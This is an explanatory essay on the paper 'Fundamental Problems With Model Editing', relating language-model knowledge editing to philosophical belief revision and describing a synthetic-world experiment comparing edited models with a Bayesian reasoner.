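# "Fundamental Problems With Model Editing": the argument that editing a language model is an unsolved belief-revision problem

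## What model editing is, and why the authors call it belief revision

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing what a trained language model outputs about a particular fact, usually by making a small change to its weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's answers. Developers want to use it to keep a model current as the world changes, remove sensitive information and correct single mistakes without the cost of retraining the model. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) counted at least 17 papers on the subject from 2023.

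*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* is a critique of model editing research by people who want it to succeed. Its five authors, four computer scientists and the philosopher Thomas Hofweber, did the work at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. They argue that editing a model is a case of belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information, and that editing therefore inherits problems philosophers have worked on for decades without settling. They ask for a better-defined goal, whereas Pinter and Elhadad, in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, argue against trusting editing as a systematic remedy at all.

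The June 2024 preprint lists 12 open problems: five about defining the task, three about building benchmarks and four about the assumption that language models have editable beliefs. Hase and colleagues published the paper the same year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, with an abstract that gives the number as 13.

### An edit and its tests

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, gave a typical reason for editing a language model, which is that its answers can be out of date. T5, BART and GPT-3 all named Theresa May as prime minister of the United Kingdom years after she had left office.

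An edit request states the new fact to install, normally as a subject, a relation and an object. A common example is "Space Needle, located in, London". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and after the prompt "The Space Needle is in" most of the probability goes to "Seattle". The edit should shift that probability to "London". The simplest method is finetuning, which calculates the direction to change each weight to make "London" more probable after that prompt, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats. Current methods often need no more than 20 to 40 such steps.

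Researchers then usually run three tests. The prompt should now yield "London". Paraphrases should get the same answer, as should a question about which city a visitor to the Space Needle should fly to. Unrelated facts should stay the same, so the model should still place the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Published results on such tests were close to perfect, but when Yang, Sun and colleagues tested edits under more realistic conditions in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, they measured a success rate of 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. They traced the gap to artificial practices in the earlier evaluations.

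Even a perfect score would leave some questions unanswered. If an edit moves the Space Needle to London, the score doesn't show what time zone the model now puts it in, or whether the model thinks Seattle has some other tower or none. Editing researchers have said that they care about such questions and that a model's knowledge should remain logically consistent after an edit, and this further goal makes editing a problem of belief revision.

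### Belief revision in outline

The dominant formal theory dates from 1985 and takes its name, AGM, from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. In the outline given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), an agent's beliefs form a set K of sentences that already contains everything that follows logically from it. A sentence is either in the set or out of it. Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p with its consequences and takes nothing away. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough else that p no longer follows from what remains. Revision, K * p, adds p and keeps the set consistent, and its standard definition combines the other two operations:

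K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first gives up the negation of p, then adds p. The requirements on revision include success (p is among the beliefs afterwards) and consistency (the resulting beliefs contain no contradiction, unless p is contradictory).

Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, adapt an example in which these requirements don't settle which belief to give up. An agent believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, so it infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then it learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Giving up any one of the three original beliefs would restore consistency. In AGM theory, a "selection function" makes this choice by picking the best of the ways to cut down the old beliefs, but Almeida and Casals point out that the theory offers limited guidance on where the preferences behind the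 choice should come from.

Two agents with the same beliefs may be right to revise them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob concludes that she won't. Their original beliefs had the same logical consequences, so a list of everything each believed would have been the same. Anyone deciding what a language model should believe after an edit has the same problem and less information.

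AGM theory has no room for degrees of belief. Bayesian epistemology does, and its two core norms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents them, are short. An agent's credences, its degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, should obey the laws of probability. And when the agent learns some evidence E and nothing else, it should drop every possibility that E rules out and scale up the rest in proportion until they sum to 1. Its credence in a hypothesis H then moves from a prior, Cr(H), to a posterior, Cr(H | E), which Bayes' theorem gives:

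Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E)

The likelihood, Cr(E | H), is how strongly the agent expects E supposing H is true. Suppose an agent has a 10% credence that Ann is an architect, and expects 60% of architects but only 5% of other people to have gone to architecture school. When it learns that Ann went to architecture school, its credence that she is an architect should rise to about 57%. By the same rule, a second agent with the same likelihoods but a prior of 1% should end at about 11%.

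### The argument in four premises

Hase and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument comes apart into four.

1. Editing researchers want a model's knowledge to stay consistent after an edit.
2. Keeping beliefs consistent in the face of new information is the aim of belief revision.
3. Belief revision has no agreed solution.
4. Language models have beliefs, and those beliefs are open to revision.

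If all four hold, then editing has no agreed solution either. The authors assert the first three but only provisionally accept the fourth, which comes from the editing literature. The last four of their twelve problems are reasons to doubt it.

The first premise is easy to grant. Mitchell and colleagues opened a conference talk on their editing method by saying that neural networks "contain many beliefs", so the vocabulary came from within the field. The second premise also looks sound, and the match goes beyond shared vocabulary. The test of whether an edit takes effect corresponds to AGM's success requirement. The test of whether unrelated facts stay the same corresponds to the principle that an agent should give up no more beliefs than it must. The paraphrase test matches less closely, because AGM theory requires the revised set to contain every logical consequence of the new belief, and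 a reworded version of the same sentence is about the least demanding consequence there is. The standard tests therefore leave out the hard part of what the researchers say they want.

### In what sense belief revision is unsolved

The third premise seems hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Hase and colleagues say belief revision has no accepted solution, but they also treat Bayesian epistemology as its gold standard, and their experiment grades a language model against a Bayesian one. If there is a gold standard, it is unclear what remains unsolved.

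There is a respectable argument for the standard. An agent with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation violates the laws of probability, because the two should sum to 1. If its credences set the prices at which it will bet, it will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is false. It will spend $105 and collect $100, losing $5 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and they have extended the argument from credences at one time to the rule for updating them.

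But Bayes' rule needs priors and likelihoods, which it does not supply. Suppose an agent has seen a hundred black ravens and no exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the two core norms alone do not settle whether the agent should become more confident that the next raven will be black, because some coherent priors would make the agent less confident. Subjective Bayesians accept every coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want further constraints, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to, a proposal that has long been controversial. Bayes' rule can therefore be the best available account of how to update without settling what the updated credence should be in most cases anyone cares about.

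Critics of model editing can object that there is no agreed standard for the result of an edit, or that there is a standard and no method meets it. The first objection applies to edits of commercial language models, because nobody can write down such a model's priors and so nobody can compute the posterior that an edit should produce. In an artificial world, experimenters can set the priors and likelihoods themselves. Each edit then has a correct result, and any shortfall is due to the method or the model, even if philosophical questions about belief revision remain open. The experiment in "Fundamental Problems With Model Editing" uses this kind of artificial world. Meeting even a definite standard can also take too much computation. Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, which means that no known procedure performs it efficiently in the worst case.

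Premise 3 is therefore defensible as a claim about standards for real models. It would be too strong if it meant that nobody knows how a rational agent should update its beliefs, and the paper's own experiment would then make no sense.

### Whether language models have beliefs to revise

Part of the argument doesn't depend on the fourth premise. Editing researchers want certain outputs to change and others to stay the same, and someone has to specify which, whatever goes on inside the model. But if the premise is false, researchers can no longer hope that correcting one belief will lead the model to revise related beliefs itself.

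Hase and colleagues describe two views of language models under which that hope is misplaced. In the first, a model is a simulator of agents. It learned from text by many authors, and the only beliefs involved are those of the author or character it is currently imitating. An edit request such as "Space Needle, located in, London" does not specify whose belief to change, and a fact successfully edited under one persona may be missing under another. In the second, the model is a database. A database has no aim of being consistent, so the people who maintain it are responsible for any conflict between its entries.

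"Fundamental Problems With Model Editing" contrasts both with the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and further training favours the kind they rate highly, which to some extent means truthful answers that do not contradict each other. As of 2024, nobody knew how far this gives a model a single outlook of its own. This makes it hard to tell why an edit fails to spread to related facts. The cause may be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or the fact that the model is still reproducing its training text without aiming for consistency.

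Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, offer a way to tell these cases apart. Hase is a co-author, and the paper appeared in the same month as the critique of editing. Dictionaries and animal tracks in snow carry information without knowing anything. Belief, on their account, requires an internal state whose standard of correctness is truth. A false belief is defective just because it is false, while there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text do not meet this requirement, even if they represent the world, because their standard of correctness is predicting the next word. If a false but simpler picture of the world predicted the text better, it would be the correct one for that model to have. Training that rewards truthfulness can add truth to the standard. Hofweber and colleagues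 concede that this argument is weakened by the fact that human raters reward what they believe to be true.

For models that pass, they define a credence. Put the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probability of every affirmative reply, as(p), and of every negative one, ds(p), and take the ratio:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

The definition doesn't require a model's credences in p and not-p to sum to 1, so they can be incoherent. The philosopher James Joyce argued that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth however the world turns out. Incoherence is therefore a fault in a model that aims at truth. The measure also assumes that the model answers honestly, and Hofweber and colleagues say it will not work for a model that has learned to lie.

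In *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, a 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Hase roughly why beliefs should have to aim at truth. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was willing to ascribe beliefs to anything, including animals and robots, whose behaviour they help to explain, and Filan wondered whether someone who only wants to understand a model needs more than that. Hase answered that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires works better when the beliefs aim at truth and stay separate from the desires. He also granted that this is hard to test for, since researchers do not yet know what a language model treats as evidence.

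*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives evidence for beliefs in language models, though only beliefs of Dennett's kind. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single hidden number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about one case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts, some about how likely something was and others about what to decide or bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse, and often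 required better odds when a decision was presented as a bet than when the same decision was worded differently.

This is some evidence against the view that a language model is a collection of unrelated voices, at least for strong models on questions of this kind. It does not show that the hidden number is meant to match the truth. Smolin and Wilder also edited no models, so we don't know how an edit would affect the number.

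They also asked whether a belief belongs to the model (one set of weights) or to the instance (those weights plus the text in context). They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case several times, then sampled several probability estimates from each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case was between stretches of reasoning. An edit to the weights reaches every instance, but this result suggests it may not determine what each instance concludes after reasoning at length. The effect is presumably smaller for plain facts, such as a tower's location, than for the uncertain judgments in the study.

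Hase and colleagues reason that if a model can hold coherent beliefs at all, some setting of its weights should make it believe the new fact and adjust its other beliefs to fit. They worry that a few steps of raising the probability of "London" won't necessarily reach that setting. Such steps are more training in next-word prediction, and the model has had no training in revising its beliefs. Its original training text and human ratings were fixed, and neither rewarded it for taking in new information over time. Hase and colleagues do cite a more hopeful finding from Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues, that models in finetuning sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative. That looks like the beginnings of a learned way to weigh evidence, and Hase and colleagues suggest that future editing methods might use it.

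Hofweber and colleagues go further and treat an edit as something done to the model from outside, not as a rational process for the model. In their view, Bayesian updating, as a rule for how an agent should respond to evidence, does not yet apply to language models because nobody has made sense of what evidence would be for one. The requirement to be coherent still applies to the model after the edit.

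That is hard to reconcile with using a Bayesian posterior as the target of an edit, and four of the critique's five authors also wrote this paper. Coherence alone is a weak requirement. A model could accept that the Space Needle is in London, change its mind about a hundred unrelated matters, and still be coherent. The posterior makes sense as a target only if the editors set the standard and want the model to believe what a rational agent with the same prior beliefs would believe after learning the same fact.

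## Why the correct result of an edit is often undefined

Even if language models have beliefs and an editing method can change them, someone still has to decide what the model should believe after the edit. The problems that Hase and colleagues raise about this decision also affect the tests researchers build.

### Background beliefs

In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel described a puzzle about evidence now known as the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green apple is neither black nor a raven, so seeing one seems to support the claim that all ravens are black, which is odd because people don't learn about ravens by looking at apples.

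The solution that Hase and colleagues adopt is to accept the apple as evidence and ask how strong it is. The answer depends on how many objects the agent thinks it has yet to see. Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/2 that all ravens are black, and the only alternative it considers is that exactly one of the N objects it has not seen is a non-black raven. It now sees one of those objects at random, and it is a green apple. On the alternative hypothesis, the agent had a 1/N chance of seeing the non-black raven instead, so the apple was less likely by a factor of (N − 1)/N. Bayes' theorem then gives:

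Cr(all ravens are black | apple) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × (N − 1)/N) = N / (2N − 1)

If N is 1, the apple was the last unseen object and the credence rises to 1. If N is 2, it rises to 2/3. If N is 100, it rises only to about 0.503, so the agent has learned almost nothing.

Agents with different values of N can all reason correctly here. Hase and colleagues conclude that a surprising answer from an edited model is not evidence of irrationality unless we know the model's background beliefs. They knew of no earlier editing study that had taken those beliefs into account. They suggest measuring them, either by asking the model or by reading them from its internal activity.

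The conclusion is right, but testers who don't know a model's priors can still sometimes say which direction an answer should move in, or give a range for it. In the example above, the credence goes up for every value of N. A model with these hypotheses and this prior would be making a mistake if its credence dropped to 0.4, however large it took the world to be.

### Learning, updating and supposing

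Suppose the edit is "Obama and Trudeau are compatriots". They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. Hase and colleagues say it is unclear what probability the edited model should give to "American" after the prompt "Obama's nationality is". They call this the problem of many possible worlds. It is common because denying almost any fact leaves several alternatives open. For example, an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify where the prime minister lives instead.

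The philosopher W. V. O. Quine used nearly the same example in 1950, asking whether Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi French if the two had been compatriots (recounted in Shaffer, 2016, *What If Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*). A world with two Italian composers seems about as close to ours as a world with two French ones, and both seem closer than a world in which the two are Nigerian. David Lewis's theory makes both "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Verdi would have been French" false, while Robert Stalnaker's makes them indeterminate. In Shaffer's view, adding the supposition to our beliefs permits either conclusion and requires neither. If so, a benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark some acceptable answers wrong.

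Hase and colleagues refer to Lewis's 1979 account, which ranks possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), the first priority in this ranking is avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, followed by keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same, and then avoiding small violations of law. Rough resemblance in later events counts for little or nothing. Lewis wanted the ranking to explain why "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, even though a world where the button failed would look more like ours.

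The ranking has counterexamples. Someone declines to bet on a coin, the coin lands heads, and a friend says, "If you had bet heads, you would have won." That seems true, but only if the coin still lands heads in the imagined world, even though the toss comes after that world departs from ours. Hase and colleagues are right that philosophers have not settled how to measure similarity between worlds.

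But Lewis's account is about counterfactuals, and learning a fact is different from supposing it. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a standard pair of sentences. Someone who learns that Oswald was innocent should conclude "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did," since somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much stranger claim, which suggests that a second assassin was waiting. "Fundamental Problems With Model Editing" presents the Obama case as a supposition in its summary table ("if Obama and Trudeau were compatriots"), but in the main text someone learns it from a reliable source.

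A Bayesian agent that learns the fact does not need to appeal to similarity. Suppose its credence was 0.0006 that both men are American, 0.0003 that both are Canadian and 0.0001 that both come from some other country. Learning that they are compatriots rules out every other possibility, so the agent scales these credences up to 60%, 30% and 10%. The priors determine the result, so this is another case of the problem of background beliefs. It is a hard case because the result depends on the ratios between tiny credences, and a language model's very low probabilities may be little more than noise. If the agent's credence in the new fact was exactly zero, the calculation would require dividing by zero.

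AGM theory, which has no credences, does use similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which an agent who learns something that contradicts its beliefs moves to the closest worlds where the new claim is true. Closeness is measured from what the agent already believed, whereas Lewis measured it from the actual world.

Learning about the world also differs from learning that the world has changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, called the first revision and the second update, and argued that the AGM rules need drastic changes before they can describe updates. Suppose you know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells you that it is a book, you should conclude that there is no magazine. But if they tell you that they have just put a book on the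 table, there may be a magazine there too.

An edit request doesn't specify which of these it is. "Space Needle, located in, London" has at least three readings, with different consequences:

| Reading | What the model should believe about the past |
|---|---|
| Revision: the model was mistaken | The Space Needle was always in London |
| Update: the world has changed | It stood in Seattle until someone moved it |
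| Supposition: the claim is false, but imagine it | It is really in Seattle, and the question is what would differ if it were in London |

Replacing an out-of-date prime minister is an update, and the model should still believe that Theresa May once held the office. Correcting a wrong birthplace is a revision. The Space Needle edit is harder to classify because researchers install it as though the model were learning it, but no real discovery or event prompted it. Its further consequences can therefore be looked up only in an imaginary world. This means Lewis's problem matters more for the test cases researchers invent than for most of the edits developers need.

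It would help to attach to each sentence the time at which it holds, as Katsuno and Mendelzon do. "Theresa May is prime minister" could then stay true of 2018 after an edit about the present. This would not settle everything, since *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) found that their theory of update rests on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. But it is possible to say which kind of change is intended, as *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026) did for a system that edits documents instead of weights. The paper treated adding facts to English Wikipedia from other language editions as revision, and changing reports to match newer sources as update.

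### Missing context and the credibility of sources

Most editing methods receive only a prompt and the desired answer. A person who hears a surprising claim usually also knows who made it, what evidence they gave and what the conversation was about, all of which affect how strongly the person should believe it.

In Bayesian terms, a person who hears a claim learns that a certain source made it, which is weaker than learning that the claim is true. Suppose the person starts with a 1% credence in the claim, and the source would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 0.1% of the time if it were false. Hearing the claim should then raise the person's credence to about 90%. If the source would instead make the claim 30% of the time when it was false, the person's credence should rise only to about 3%. When an edit request names no source, there is no way to choose between these results.

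Developers also have incompatible goals for how easily a model should change. They want it to accept their own corrections whatever it believed before, but to resist when a stranger tries to persuade it of something false. They would also like it to be hard for anyone to remove a model's safety training by finetuning. Hase and colleagues point out that editing evaluations do not distinguish these situations. The standard test counts an edit as a failure whenever the new answer does not appear, even if the model was right to reject it.

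Belief revision theorists have studied agents that refuse. In credibility-limited revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, there is a set C of credible sentences. If a new sentence p belongs to C, the agent revises its beliefs in the ordinary way, and otherwise it changes nothing:

K ? p = K * p if p is in C, and K ? p = K otherwise

This allows for refusal, but C is a set of sentences, so a claim is treated the same whether it comes from the developer or a stranger. It therefore doesn't capture what developers want.

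A model might instead learn for itself which sources to rely on. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) found some evidence of this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on questions about famous people, with each name replaced by a random string. The training text also included definitions that linked a string to a person. Each definition carried one of two tags, also random strings. One tag marked reliable definitions, which always agreed with the answers to the training questions, and the other marked unreliable definitions, which never did.

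In a second round of finetuning, the model saw only new definitions, this time all correct, whichever tag they carried. It then answered questions about the new strings slightly better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag, a statistically significant difference. Nothing in the second round rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first round must have changed how it learned. The effect was stronger in larger models and also appeared in other model families.

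The effect was also fragile. It disappeared when the person's name came before the random string in the definition. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them too much, and absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. On a test that asked directly for the person's name, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, though the result reversed when they combined the two rounds of training. These experiments on toy data show that finetuning can make a model sensitive to sources, but not that it will give a real source the weight it deserves.

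Tests with sources in the prompt are less encouraging. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise a topic from one reliable and one unreliable source, with instructions to ignore the unreliable one. No model kept the unreliable source out of its summaries entirely. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models four-option multiple-choice questions, each with a prediction from a source of stated reliability. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its prediction should have no effect. If a source is right 0% of the time, the option it predicts must be wrong. Both models moved substantially towards the predicted option in both cases.

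A model can misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly and fail to use the judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates these failures. In the predictor experiment, the prompt gave the models the reliability, and they failed to use it. These experiments change no weights, and a model might treat a source differently in finetuning, but the results suggest that adding a source to an edit request would not be enough. In experiments with their document editor, Martin and Van Durme left out new claims that contradicted the existing text, because they regard judging which source to trust as an open problem.

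### Extreme edits and the cost of consistency

In AI safety, a system is corrigible if people can change its behaviour even when it has an incentive to resist. Hase and colleagues apply the word to beliefs, so that a completely corrigible model would accept any edit. They want this partly for testing, because a method that can change a model's most deeply held beliefs should also be able to change minor ones. Editing in a false claim such as "the moon is made of cheese" is a convenient test.

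Nobody knows what else would be true if the moon were made of cheese. The Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or the history of the solar system might have been different from the start. We can at least list the main alternatives for the Obama and Trudeau edit, but we can't do that here. Testers can check that the model now says the moon is made of cheese, but they have no standard for judging the rest of its answers. Hase and colleagues allow that some edits, such as 2 + 2 = 5, may be so absurd that no method should have to handle them.

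"Fundamental Problems With Model Editing" also raises the question of how much computation a model should use to make its beliefs consistent. A person who notices something puzzling thinks about it for a while and then moves on, which is usually rational. A language model that acts as an agent must also choose between resolving inconsistencies in its beliefs and doing its task. What it should believe after an edit may therefore depend on how long it has to think, and the best result it can reach in that time may still contain some contradictions.

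Researchers can easily fix part of this problem, without settling any philosophical question, by controlling for how much computation each editing method uses. A method that searches through hundreds of related facts might beat one that takes 20 training steps simply because it uses more computation. As of 2024, Hase and colleagues knew of one editing paper that reported running times and none that measured how performance changed with the computation spent.

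### How the problems reach the benchmarks

To test whether an edit has the right consequences, researchers need to know what those consequences should be. Suppose biologists discover a new species and a developer edits a model to add the fact that it is a vertebrate. That should change the model's credence that the species is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. Most people don't know enough zoology to judge, experts may reasonably disagree, and people are generally poor at estimating probabilities.

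Collecting many opinions does not solve this. If half the annotators say 5% and half say 65%, the average is 35%, which none of them believes. Hase and colleagues say there is no agreed way to turn such disagreement into a single label.

Other test items have no clear answer even before the edit. One dataset used in editing research labels "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" as true, though that depends on whether the phrase covers someone with $20 left at the end of the month or someone with $1,000. Another labels "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false. A third accepts only "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, though a Google search listed 13 professions. A sensible model might dispute these questions, and the benchmark would count that as an error. Unlike the problem with the venomous vertebrate example, these problems come mostly from poor choice of test items, and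 more careful researchers could remove them.

The third difficulty is that almost all evaluations test changing a true answer into a false one, which is convenient because it is easy to find facts that a model already knows. But developers mostly want to correct mistakes, and earlier work by Hase and others found that this is harder than inserting falsehoods. Success on the usual tests may therefore overstate how well a method would correct a model's mistakes.

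Testing corrections requires questions that the model gets wrong. As models improve, those questions become harder, until only specialists can check the answers or work out what follows from them. Testers can avoid this problem by asking about events from after the model's training data ends, since the new answers are easy to look up. But these are updates in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense, not corrections, and a method that handles them well may still do badly on an old misconception that appears throughout the training text.

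### Edits with clear consequences

Editing researchers can reply that they don't need a general theory of rational belief to test an edit. When a country gets a new prime minister, the model should name the new one however a user words the question, and it should stop saying that the old one is in office. If a user asks where the prime minister was born, the model should give the new one's birthplace. These requirements are clear without ranking possible worlds. Engineers test many systems without defining the correct output for every case.

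This reply is good, and it covers many of the edits that developers have practical reasons to make. Hase and colleagues distinguish certain consequences of an edit from probable ones, and they note that existing benchmarks test the certain ones. A method that fails on these has failed by any reasonable standard, even though harder cases exist.

Even the clear cases assume that the model keeps certain other beliefs. The new prime minister's birthplace, for example, follows from the edit only if the model keeps its other beliefs about that person. In the example from Almeida and Casals about John, Pedro and Massaguassú, logic alone did not determine which belief to give up. This assumption is harmless for prime ministers because everyone agrees on what to hold fixed. People also agree that the Space Needle is now in England if it is in London, but they may disagree about whether anyone ever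 built a tower in Seattle.

The reply also helps little with probable consequences, and many consequences of ordinary facts are only probable. If an edit changes a model's belief about where someone went to university, the model's credences about that person's occupation should change too. Testers can sometimes check the direction of that change, but without the model's priors and likelihoods they can't say how large it should be. A model whose credences moved in the right direction could still be far too confident.

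## The test against an ideal Bayesian reasoner

To measure such changes, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world and set its probabilities themselves. They trained a language model on sentences about this world, edited it, and compared its probabilities with those of a Bayesian model that had received the same sentences and edits.

### The artificial world

The facts came from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as a subject, a relation and an object. Hase and colleagues kept 100,000 facts with ten relations between them, and made five of the relations depend on the other five:

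| Upstream property | Downstream property |
|---|---|
| School | Occupation |
| Place of birth | Citizenship |
| Playing position | Sports team |
| Sport | Time zone |
| Kind of thing | Country |

An upstream property makes some downstream properties more likely without guaranteeing them. For example, someone who went to a school of architecture is probably an architect. The pairs came from an optimisation that favoured relations often recorded for the same subject, which may explain why sport is used to predict time zone.

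For each fact, the corpus has ten sentences of the form "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". They don't all agree, but at least six name the object that counts as true. About 20% of the facts have a known upstream property. For these, the objects are drawn at random from what Wikidata records for everyone with that property, so the sentences about Arthur Green's occupation reflect the occupations of people from his school, regardless of his own. The other 80% can't be inferred from other facts, so a model has to memorise them.

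Another million sentences label a claim as true or false, and 400,000 more use "and", "or" and "not". The corpus has 204 million tokens (words or parts of words).

Hase and colleagues trained a scaled-down version of Mistral 7B, with 83 million parameters, from scratch, so its background beliefs could only have come from the corpus. After five passes through the corpus, the model had memorised more than 90% of the facts.

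The researchers edited the model with LoRA, a form of finetuning that leaves the original weights in place and learns a small correction to add to them. Each correction was a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, and each edit took 40 gradient steps. Earlier studies had found that this worked about as well as specialised editing methods such as ROME, which also makes rank-one changes. Of the 5,000 edit requests tested, half contradicted the corpus and half agreed with it.

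### The Bayesian reasoner

The Bayesian model learns by counting. For an upstream property such as school, it takes the number of sentences that name each possible object, adds one, and divides by the total:

P(object | subject, relation) = (1 + count of that object) / (sum of 1 + count over all objects)

The 1 added to each count is the prior. It makes all objects equally likely before the reasoner sees any sentences, and it keeps the probability of an unseen object above zero so that an edit can still raise it.

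For a downstream property such as occupation, the model averages over the schools the person may have attended:

P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person)

It estimates P(occupation | school) by pooling everyone who may have gone to that school. If 80% of the sentences about Arthur Green's education name Harvard and 20% name Yale, then 80% of his occupation counts go into Harvard's totals and 20% into Yale's.

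Each edit request counts as a number of extra sentences, called its weight. The reported experiments used the smallest weight that raised the new object's probability to at least 0.95. Fixing a weight solves part of the problem of missing context, because each new fact then comes with a stated amount of evidence.

To see how an edit spreads, suppose there are only three schools, and the corpus links a certain person to them 6, 4 and 0 times (the numbers are invented). The edit is the statement that she went to the third.

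| School | Times seen | Probability before | Probability after | Chance that a graduate is a politician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 7/13 | 7/240 | 0.1 |
| Second | 4 | 5/13 | 5/240 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0 | 1/13 | 228/240 | 0.7 |

The edit needs a weight of 227, because (1 + 227) / (13 + 227) is exactly 0.95. Before the edit, the probability that she is a politician is 0.1 × 12/13 + 0.7 × 1/13, or about 0.15. Afterwards it is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.67. Under the Bayesian model, she is now probably a politician, even though the edit was not about her occupation.

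### What the edits did

In the table below, accuracy is how often the language model's top answer matched the Bayesian model's. The error in probability is the average distance between the two models' probabilities. The right-hand column covers only edits that should have changed the answer about the subject's downstream property.

| Measure | All edits, before → after | Edits that should change the downstream answer |
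|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 1.00 |
| Accuracy on the same subject's downstream fact | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.97 → 0.01 |
| Accuracy on another subject, same relation | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| Error in probability, edited fact | 0.23 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.04 |
| Error in probability, downstream fact | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.34 → 0.59 |

These edits would do very well on the usual tests, since the model learned the new fact every time and facts about other subjects hardly changed. But the edits almost never carried over to downstream facts. In one test case, Hase and colleagues changed the school of Grace Stone Coates from "scions" to San Salvador University. In the artificial world, her most likely occupation should then change from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model learned the new school without changing her occupation.

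The fall from 0.97 to 0.01 reflects a change in the correct answers rather than damage to the model's knowledge. A language model that kept all its old answers would have scored between 0 and 0.03 on these cases, so 0.01 is about what we would expect if the edits had no effect on downstream answers. The overall figure is 0.76 because most edits didn't change the correct downstream answer. The two columns are consistent if the correct answer changed in a little under a fifth of the test cases.

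The language model's probabilities were already off by about 0.24 on average before any editing. It had memorised the most common answers much better than it had learned how common they were.

Hase and colleagues also looked separately at facts that the language model had failed to learn in training. Edits corrected all of these, and accuracy on the downstream facts fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. This result is only modestly encouraging because the Bayesian model's corpus already contained the correct fact. The edit therefore called for little change in the Bayesian model's downstream answer, and so for little change in the language model's.

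### Logical coherence

A second set of tests compares the language model's probabilities with each other, without using the Bayesian model. The probability of "San Salvador University" after "Grace Stone Coates educated at" should equal the probability of "true" after the whole sentence and "is". The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1. For two claims A and B, the tests require:

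P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

Before editing, the average errors were 0.40 for true/false sentences, 0.22 for negation, 0.34 for "and" and 0.21 for "or". The last three changed by at most 0.01 after editing, so editing did not cause those failures. The small model had memorised sentences containing "and", "or" and "not" but apparently had not learned what the words mean. Editing did increase the true/false error, from 0.40 to 0.52. It raised the probability of the new object without making the model treat the whole sentence as true.

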